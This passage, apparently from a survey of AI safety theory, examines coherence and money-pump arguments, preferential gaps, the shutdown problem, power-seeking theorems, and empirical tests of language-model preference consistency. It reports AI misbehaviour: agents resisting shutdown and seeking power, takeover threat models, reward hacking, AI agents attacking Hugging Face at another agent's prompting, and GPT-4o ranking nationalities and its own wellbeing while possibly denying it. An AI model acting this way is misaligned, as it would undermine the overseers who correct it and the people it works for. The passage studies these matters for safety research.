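The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first of these premises in 2023. Its defenders often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to follow a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it leaves the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. For example, refusing to trade dominates paying three pennies for one's own cup of coffee. Thornley examined the cited theorems and argued that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid being liable to follow a dominated strategy.

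The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to expected utility and does not involve dominated strategies. The same is true of a later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. They show that if an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

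The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable AI must have consistent preferences. Under the theorem, an agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of non-zero probabilities to every possibility if and only if no other policy dominates it. However, the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that they have to be.

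Thornley also thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness and confused transitivity with the absence of cycles. If the coffee drinker cared only about taste, he would be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but would still prefer three to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle, and the pumps described so far wouldn't work on him.

Despite the criticism, *Math for AI safety* still calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern result a coherence theorem, but it treats competition, which weeds out exploitable agents, as a separate reason to expect utility maximisers. This fits Thornley's point, because the theorem does not establish that agents face such competition.

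### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it looks. An agent that faces a choice always ends up doing something, but it may be unable to rank the options, which is different from being indifferent between them. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and one extra bill in either pot would settle the choice. If she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and cannot rank them, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't help her decide. She prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them.

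Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one has incomplete preferences. No utility function can represent such preferences, because it would have to give the album the same number as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, yet give those two different numbers.

A trader might try to profit from this. The woman has the egg and the dollar, and he offers her the album for both. She has no preference either way, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept that too, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't require her to accept either offer. *Absolutist AI* (2023) makes the same concession, citing Gustafsson: an agent with incomplete preferences may follow a dominated strategy, but nobody can show that it must.

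Thornley proposes removing the risk with a rule against taking any option that you like less than one you have already turned down. The woman has given up the egg and the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. She loses nothing by this, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

He also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it takes its own later choices into account. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would make it act against its preferences if it forbade Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

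### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson thinks that rationality requires complete preferences, and he has a more elaborate pump for agents that lack them. Suppose the woman has only the egg and cannot rank it against the album, even if either comes with a loss of a dollar or two. The trader will make these offers one at a time and leave as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
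2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she reached the last offer, she might accept it. So refusing a free swap could leave her with the album and a dollar less, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album. A cautious person would therefore accept the free swap. This means that when the trader asks for $2, she is choosing between paying it and getting the album, and she might do either. Refusing to pay $1 could then lead to her paying $2, and again could not get her anything she prefers. So, if she is cautious, she pays the $1 at once, although she could have kept the egg for nothing.

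Thornley's rule also defeats this pump. If she had refused the album when it was free, she would not take it at a cost of $1, and if she had refused to pay $1, she would not pay $2. Neither outcome she feared can happen, so she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson does not allow such a rule, because he assumes that the rational choice depends only on the options still available. On this view, an offer she refused earlier is a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket to a film that turns out to be bad. The principle is plausible as advice to people but much weaker as a prediction about machines, because a programmer can have a machine keep a list of refused offers and consult it. Perhaps philosophers should call this machine irrational, but no trader could use these pumps to profit from its irrationality, so the pumps would put no pressure on it to change.

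Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the standard version of independence assume completeness, so they have little force against an agent with preferential gaps.

### The replies to Thornley

One critic claimed to be able to prove the missing theorem in a few lines. The critic argued that a trader can pump any agent whose preferences form a cycle. If the agent has no preference between two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a pump, and the agent will not object. The complete class theorem then covers the remaining agents. Thornley replied that his rule lets the agent object, and that showing cyclic preferences can be pumped does not prove that preferences must be transitive.

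Another reader offered a money pump for a different violation of transitivity. An agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar for B and another for A, and then accepts a dollar from the trader to go back to C, so the trader gains a dollar overall. Thornley accepted this example but noted that it doesn't cover an agent with a preferential gap between A and C rather than indifference.

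The first critic then asked for a concrete case of an agent that breaks the axioms without following a dominated strategy, and suspected that such agents would resemble rocks, which nobody can exploit because they want nothing. A commenter's example comes close. An agent collects apples and bananas, and prefers one basket to another only if it contains more of one fruit and no less of the other. It swaps three apples and one banana for one apple and three bananas. Someone then offers it two apples and one banana. It might normally accept, since it prefers neither basket to the other, but it refuses because the basket it gave up earlier was better than the one on offer. Unlike a rock, this agent has wants and acts on them, but it never takes a basket worse than one it turned down.

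A stronger criticism is that, to be safe from money pumps, an agent needs either complete preferences or all three of a memory, some knowledge of future offers and a special rule. The reader who raised this thought it suggested that advanced agents would be very close to expected utility maximisers, and added that an agent with one preferential gap hardly differs from one. Thornley agreed about a single gap but said that an agent can have many, and may then behave quite differently. He also conceded that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, might get something close to a utility maximiser. He denies only that money pumps are likely to turn an agent into one later.

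The dispute over completeness isn't settled. Bales, who rejects the overall argument for other reasons, suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI will behave.

### How much a capable AI would gain from consistency

Bales points out that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. The nearest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.1% or 0.0001% chance. That may be a poor use of money, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny, so the loss is not certain. An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might behave this way, and its designer might approve of that behavior.

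Even where a pump exists, Bales doubts that optimisation would remove every weakness to it. Successful institutions have such weaknesses. Suppose a company's board decides by majority vote between three plans:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite hard competition, presumably because rivals rarely manage to money-pump a board or because voting has other advantages.

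An inconsistency in an AI's preferences does no harm until events trigger it or another agent exploits it. To exploit it, an agent has to know about the AI's preferences and have the right goods to trade. Consistent preferences also don't protect the AI from liars or from investors who know more about the stock market. Developers with limited time might do better to teach the AI about finance than to make its preferences consistent.

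An agent with inconsistent preferences can see fixing them as a mistake. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its successor. It could break the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, but the successor would then pay to swap C for A, and the AI itself prefers C. This is a problem for Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving system would make its own preferences consistent.

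The pressure towards consistency also depends on what developers reward. *Absolutist AI* discusses training systems to obey absolute constraints, with a reward that depends on more than the value of outcomes. An agent trained this way has no incentive to abandon its constraints just because they don't fit expected utility theory. Other training methods may hide gaps in people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers generally collect human judgements by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them call the two incomparable.

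Consistent preferences would still help an AI a lot if it traded all day with people looking for weaknesses. Bales accepts that exploitation probably pushes systems some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often. He also mentions that more intelligent systems may be less consistent, which a later section discusses.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

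Bales argues that even if the argument succeeded and a capable AI was certain to act as if it maximised expected utility, we would have learned nothing about what it would do. He describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to get an apple back. The agent may make these trades, which look like a textbook money pump, because it likes having a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and considers three pennies a fair price.

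In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah had pointed out more generally that for any sequence of actions, one can write a utility function that gives a positive number to those actions and zero to everything else. A robot that only twitches is maximising the utility of twitching. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the utility function covers whole histories of actions. Even the agent with the fruit baskets fits such a function, because its odd refusals depend on its history.

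This is compatible with the claim that some agents cannot be utility maximisers, because the two claims concern different outcomes. The agent with the fruit baskets has no utility function over baskets, but it has one over histories of trades.

Gustafsson replies to the fruit-trading example by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. If rationality requires indifference between an apple at noon and an apple at three, the trader with the three pennies has been pumped after all. This rule keeps expected utility theory from being empty as a theory of how people ought to choose. It is less useful for predicting what an AI will do, because an AI may care about something that no rational person would.

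Predicting what an AI will do requires some assumption about its utility function. Bales suggests studying the systems that current methods produce, or arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple goals. An AI that values every game of chess it wins, anywhere and at any time, has a use for more computers and a reason to stay switched on. A trading program might instead assign a utility of 1 to the most profitable legal trade and 0 to everything else. Both maximise utility, but only the chess AI has an obvious reason to take over a data centre. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that coherence alone reveals little about which goals an advanced AI would pursue.

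### Whether arguments about AI risk need perfect rationality

Some conclusions that people drew from money pumps hold under weaker assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a result that Thornley published in 2024 about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off button. He assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy a weakened version of independence, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices. Under these and a few other conditions, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that thinks it would do better switched off will try to get it pressed. The listed conditions do not include completeness, and an agent with a preferential gap between the two outcomes might have no reason to interfere in either direction, so incomplete preferences may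 be useful for safety.

Other results concern power. Suppose a robot can turn left, where only one outcome is possible, or right, where it can later choose between two others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. Two of them are on the right, so a perfectly rational robot turns right with probability 2/3. If being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves 99 others open, the same reasoning gives a 99% chance that it prefers to stay on.

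Alexander Turner and colleagues developed this idea into a theorem in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their aim as showing that, in some sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Their theorem concerned optimal agents, which always choose the best available policy. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the optimality requirement in 2022.

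The robot shows why the requirement isn't essential. Suppose it is careless and heads towards its favourite outcome only 80% of the time. The chance that it turns right is

0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6

which is still more than half. With 99 outcomes on one side and one on the other, it is about 79%. The tendency disappears only if the robot's choices have no connection with its goals. Perfect rationality strengthens the effect but does not create it.

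The calculation depends much more on the assumption that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. Developers don't choose goals at random, so this assumption doesn't hold for a robot trained to switch itself off every evening.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although he doubts that optimisation makes them do so. He uses this assumption as a simple way to say that an agent is good at pursuing its goals, whatever they are. He then imagines drawing a utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and proves that several kinds of power are useful for most such functions.

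He also proves that this often gives no prediction, because many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Running a hospital and running a newspaper, for example, each let a person do things that the other does not. The prediction improves when one option gives almost absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could get whatever it most wanted, so nearly any goal would favour that option. The argument is therefore strongest for extremely powerful systems, and weaker for an assistant choosing between two ordinary jobs.

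Thorstad thinks that even proofs like these leave out the important step. To support the fear of catastrophe, one has to show that AI agents would want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would disempower humanity to get it. Money is useful for most of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Likewise, a perfectly rational AI agent with decent goals might not disempower humanity, and one with bad goals could do great harm even if it made many mistakes.

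Thorstad doubts that developers would deploy an agent with sufficiently terrible goals, partly because he thinks language models understand instructions well. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and explained why. This is weak evidence, because the reward hacking results in the previous section show that a model can correctly identify what people want and still do something else. His stronger argument is that known cases of learned goals going wrong fall far short of catastrophe. In one, a program trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

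According to *Math for AI safety*, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after adopting the goal of hacking it from another AI agent, not from any human. This was far more serious than hoarding keys, but far less serious than the end of human control. People could see that the agents were dangerous without showing that their preferences were complete and transitive.

### How researchers model agents in 2026

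*Math for AI safety* describes two ways to model an agent. The older one is the utility maximiser, which is much like Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational agent. It updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Its main drawback is that it assumes unlimited computation. An agent that tracks 300 yes-or-no facts must allow for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Many combinations may be irrelevant, but the agent would have to find out which, as Dennett's robots had to.

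*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that maximising expected utility isn't always worth the computation, even for an agent that could do it. Bales replies that this objection isn't decisive, because a system can describe the world more coarsely or approximate the best choice, and expected utility theory may still predict roughly what it does. Bounded optimality is a standard of rationality that takes limits on computation into account.

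The other model comes from neuroscience and treats an agent as an active predictor. Its beliefs have to come from a simple family that it can afford to compute, and it uses whichever member of the family fits best. Its goal is a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. It then looks for a policy π with a low score on

F(π) = Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x)

where x is an observation, z is the hidden state of the world, and both sums run over time. The first term is the average surprise of what the agent expects to observe, measured against its goal. Suppose a creature's goal gives a body temperature of 37°C a probability of 0.9 and one of 34°C a probability of 0.01. The surprise is about 0.1 at 37°C and 4.6 at 34°C, so the creature puts on a coat. The second term is the information that the agent expects its observations to give it about the world, and it makes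 the agent curious.

The two models are more similar than they look. If the utility of a history is the sum of log g(x) over its observations, minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected utility. The models differ in the approximate beliefs and in the value the predictor places on information for its own sake. A utility maximiser values information only because it leads to better decisions later, and working out that value takes a lot of planning. The predictor uses a substitute that takes less computation and looks one step ahead.

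Some recent theorems start from competence instead of axioms. *Math for AI safety* reports a result by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel that any agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions. An algorithm can extract that model from the agent's choices. For goals made of n steps in sequence, the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail. So an agent can be far from perfectly rational and still have to know a good deal about the world.

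Working out what an agent wants from its behaviour is harder, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. This is the difficulty Shah raised, and observers cannot tell which combination is right without further assumptions. Bales recommends using several models, including expected utility, looser ideas of goal-directedness and game theory, because each is likely to miss something. For existing language models, researchers can also test directly whether a model satisfies the axioms, by offering it many choices and checking whether its answers are consistent.

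## Testing whether language models choose consistently

Researchers have two main ways of testing whether a language model's choices are consistent. In one, which comes from economics, they give the model money to spend at changing prices. In the other, they ask it thousands of times which of two outcomes it prefers, then look for a single utility function that fits the answers.

### Buying fruit at changing prices

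Suppose a model has $12 a day to spend on apples and oranges, and prices change overnight.

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Purchase | Cost that day of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 oranges | $9 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 oranges | $9 |

On each day, the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $3 left for more fruit. Its Monday purchase therefore implies that it prefers Monday's basket, while its Tuesday purchase implies that it prefers Tuesday's. If more fruit is always better and the model's tastes have not changed, no utility function fits both purchases.

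Economists call the rule against such contradictions the generalized axiom of revealed preference. It also covers contradictions that run through a chain of several purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases obeys the rule if and only if some utility function could explain all of them. He also devised a score for the size of a violation, on which a perfectly consistent shopper gets 1. In the example, the contradiction disappears if the researcher compares each purchase only with baskets that cost less than 75% of the money spent, so the score is 0.75.

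*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on 25 decisions of this kind in each of four areas, including food and financial risk. The model's average score was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

The test was easier than it sounds. A program that always spent half its money on each good would score 1 without considering any preferences, and the model had only two goods to choose between. The model may also have been less consistent under other conditions. In a 2025 study, Wen found that models broke the rule much more often when the prompt gave them a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of these tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

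### Checks that need no right answers

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes budget tests as one of three general checks on AI systems. His paper is theoretical and tests no models. He likes these checks because they detect contradictions among a model's own responses, so nobody has to know the right answers. Each check also rests on a theorem like Afriat's, so if a model passes, no further analysis of the same answers can show that it broke that standard of rationality.

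Another check concerns probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain. By its own estimates, it should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It would then spend $1.10 to receive exactly $1, a guaranteed loss known as a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a model is safe from Dutch books if its probabilities obey the laws of probability.

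In the remaining test, a model repeatedly divides money among investments that pay out in different circumstances, as their prices change. The model passes if one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all its choices. It fails if, for example, it invests as though rain were likely on some occasions and unlikely on others, and the prices can't explain the difference. Andrews found no study that had tried this test on language models.

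He does cite evidence on the simpler ones. Paleka and colleagues found in 2025 that models contradicted themselves when they forecast logically related events, even after reasoning at length, and that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in the same year that Dutch books and money pumps can exploit language models' inconsistencies. A model could therefore face an adversary like the trader with the coffee cups, though nobody has shown that such trades put much pressure on the models people use.

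Andrews suggests that developers could also penalise violations during training. He stresses that this would not give a model good aims.

### Fitting a utility function to thousands of answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have consistent preferences across very different subjects. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each version ten times.

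Because a model's answers can vary, their method gives each outcome a range of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a difference in utility into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

Suppose every variance is one half, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. If a model chooses a kayak over a parrot 84% of the time, and a parrot over $10 84% of the time, the kayak must be one unit above the parrot and the parrot one unit above the $10. The kayak is then two units above the $10, and the model should choose it over the $10 about 98% of the time. If the model usually takes the $10, its preferences form a cycle and no utilities fit all three results. The researchers tested the fit by predicting choices they had not used to calculate the utilities.

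These predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on a standard test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

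Some of those values were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Greater consistency would not improve a model that ranks people this way.

### Order, wording and the missing option

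When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no strong preference between two outcomes, they often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. Averaging the answers across both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and it made the utilities fit much better.

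That explanation is reasonable for a model that picks the same letter only in close cases, but less convincing for one that ignores the options altogether. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimates what models would pay for particular features, the small model Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias of this kind, and GPT-4o had little or none. Averaging over the orders also hides this bias, which matters to users because they normally ask a question once, in one order.

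Wording seems to be less of a problem, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Mazeika and colleagues questioned both in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The models' rankings stayed very similar.

Requiring models to choose may matter more. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to reply "equal preference" or "depends". Every model gave one of these neutral answers to at least 48.2% of the questions about its stated preferences, and some gave only neutral answers. A test that accepts only A or B would have recorded a preference each time. Some of this neutrality may be a cautious habit from training, and a forced choice can reveal a real leaning. But "depends" may also reflect a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, which a forced choice would hide.

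Cycles are also harder to detect when a model's answers vary. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that variation need not be irrational, since a chooser with transitive preferences may sometimes make a mistake, or its preferences may shift. Suppose a model answered each question using the ranking of Alice, Bob or Carol from the company board in the previous section, picked at random. Its most frequent choices would form a cycle, even though none of the three rankings contains one.

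### Improving an option can make a model reject it

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. Suppose a model prefers saving a forest to building a museum, and prefers saving the forest and its rare birds to saving the forest alone. It should then choose the forest and birds over the museum. If it chooses the museum, its preferences form a cycle.

The researchers took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. People and another model checked the ladders, and 100 passed. The models being tested then chose between every step and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and unrelated statement only if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's step as the steps improved.

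The average pass rate across 16 model versions was 59.5%. The table shows pass rates for the models tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

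Reasoning made every model more consistent except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini and, even with reasoning, slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

The models did understand the ladders. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Their choices also tended to move in the right direction as the outcome improved. So most failures are local reversals in a sensible trend, and one reversal anywhere on the ladder is enough to fail. A model with an 8% chance of a reversal at each of the six steps up would pass only about 60% of the time.

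The score also wrongly passes a model that rejects all seven versions of an outcome, because its willingness to choose the outcome never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best pass rate, but its choices changed little from step to step and had a clear upward trend less often than any other model's. It had also written the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

The low pass rates are compatible with *Utility Engineering*'s finding that cycles are rare. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 usually differ a lot and are easy to rank, while neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly. A fitted utility function can therefore predict most choices correctly and still be unreliable for small improvements.

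That is a problem for software that needs precise values. In some systems, a language model turns a person's description of what they like into numbers, which another program uses to rank the options. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines this practice and concludes that the model's judgments are inconsistent with each other.

### Human biases and errors that people do not make

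Models contradict themselves more on some subjects than on others. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, models without reasoning passed 68% of the time on ladders about human life and other species, but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. With reasoning, the first figure rose to 89%, but the other two hardly changed. Random errors would probably be spread more evenly, which suggests that some of the inconsistency has another source. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote their training text.

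Models may have picked up a bias about time in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that the larger models discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Under hyperbolic discounting, a month's delay matters much more if it starts today than if it starts in a year. Suppose that waiting n months divides the value of money by 1 + 0.2n. A model with this rule prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, because the later sum is worth only about $917 to it. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, and after a year it will switch to the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues take the result as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the larger models were also becoming more like people in a way that makes plans inconsistent.

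Other human biases have faded in newer models. Andrews reports that Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found in 2023 that early language models departed from rational choice and that later ones did so less. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and those that reasoned before answering complied more often. They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. When choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, it nearly always took whichever paid more on average. People tend to give probabilities the wrong weight and to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, but Qwen3-4B did very little of either.

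The model was more consistent than people in this respect, but not necessarily wiser. If Bernoulli's poor man had followed a rule of taking the highest average payout, he would have kept his lottery ticket. Anyone who used such a model to predict how people gamble would also overestimate their rationality.

Qwen3 exaggerated some human tendencies. Many people prefer a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance, and Qwen3 almost always did. Fear makes people more cautious, but when the prompt told Qwen3 to feel even mildly afraid, it stopped gambling however good the odds were. People tend to demand more for something they own than they would pay to buy it, but Tak and colleagues found the reverse in the models, an error that is hard to explain as an imitation of people.

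Always choosing the first option is another error that few people would make. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a related error, in which some models do not treat two identical investments alike. Most models in that paper had a preference between nearly any two options, but none did well on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option should not change how a chooser ranks the first two. A diner breaks this rule if he chooses chicken over fish but switches to fish when he hears that there is also beef. People make this mistake too, and shops exploit it by displaying an overpriced product to make another look like a bargain.

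### Whether a ranking predicts what a model does

If a fitted utility function describes a model's goals, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the method from *Utility Engineering*, and their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked each model to write entries for a competition, such as essays, grant proposals and translations. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of 1,000 people from a certain country. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in half the prompts and from the bottom third in the rest. Other models judged the entries in pairs without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

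The entries written for a favourite outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models were capable of better work, since entries written with a prompt to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one. Entries from models called "world-class" beat entries from models called "skilled" 61.2% of the time. Consequences also had some effect, as entries for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

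A person who ranked an outcome highly but made no effort to bring it about might be failing to act on her own goal. In these models, the ranking more likely never reflected a goal. Zhou and Ackerman infer that disturbing preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That may be too reassuring, because a 2026 study they cite, by Slama and colleagues, found that models' preferences did predict which charities they recommended and which requests they refused. A model that values some nationalities above others could write equally good essays for all of them and still give biased advice about where to send aid. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models.

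Even if a ranking predicted such advice, it would tell us little about how a model handles longer work. In these tests, a model answers one short question or writes one short text and then starts afresh, without having to deal with the results. An agent that runs a business for months has to remember what it decided, keep to a plan when something goes wrong, and notice when it is losing money. A model could be perfectly consistent in its answers about all 500 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and still fail at all three of these tasks.

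## Measuring whether AI failures are consistent or random

Researchers can also test whether a model's mistakes are consistent. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes a file the user needed. If it deletes the same file in all ten attempts, it has misunderstood the job or is pursuing another goal. If it deletes a different file each time, and sometimes none, it is unreliable and probably wasn't pursuing any particular goal. The nanny with the jars would fail consistently, as would most of the machines in arguments about AI risk.

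### The hot mess theory

In *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues that many fears about superintelligence assume it would pursue one goal single-mindedly. People are apparently the cleverest creatures on Earth, yet they have conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves. He observed that when language models went wrong, they did something badly thought out, and a small change in the prompt could alter the result. They almost never pursued some other clear goal. He proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, meaning that it looks less like the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. This is a looser standard than having coherent preferences.

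He tested the idea with a survey of 14 scientists he knew. Four people listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody ranked both, and he did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

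Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question differently. The question covered both how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A person with many unrelated ambitions might score low on the first and high on the second. The raters may also have given lower coherence scores to entities they found hard to understand. In his example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of its actions because it is cleverer.

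The list of institutions is also skewed toward famous ones. An institution can become famous by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither will rarely make the list. The cleverer institutions on the list could therefore seem less single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general.

Even if the theory is right, a less coherent agent can be more dangerous. People, for example, may be less coherent than sea anemones but are much more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If total ability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective ability rises from 8 to 40.

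### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, did the work through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is

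error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means its errors are entirely random. To score a whole test, the researchers add up the variance on every question and divide the sum by the total error.

For example, an answer to a question with four options can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If A is correct, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), and choosing B gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the chosen answer and the right one, which is 0 if the choice is right and 1 + 1 = 2 if it is wrong.

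Suppose a model is right half the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random.

- Its average error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.
- Its average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), so bias² is (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3.
- The rest of the error is variance, which is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

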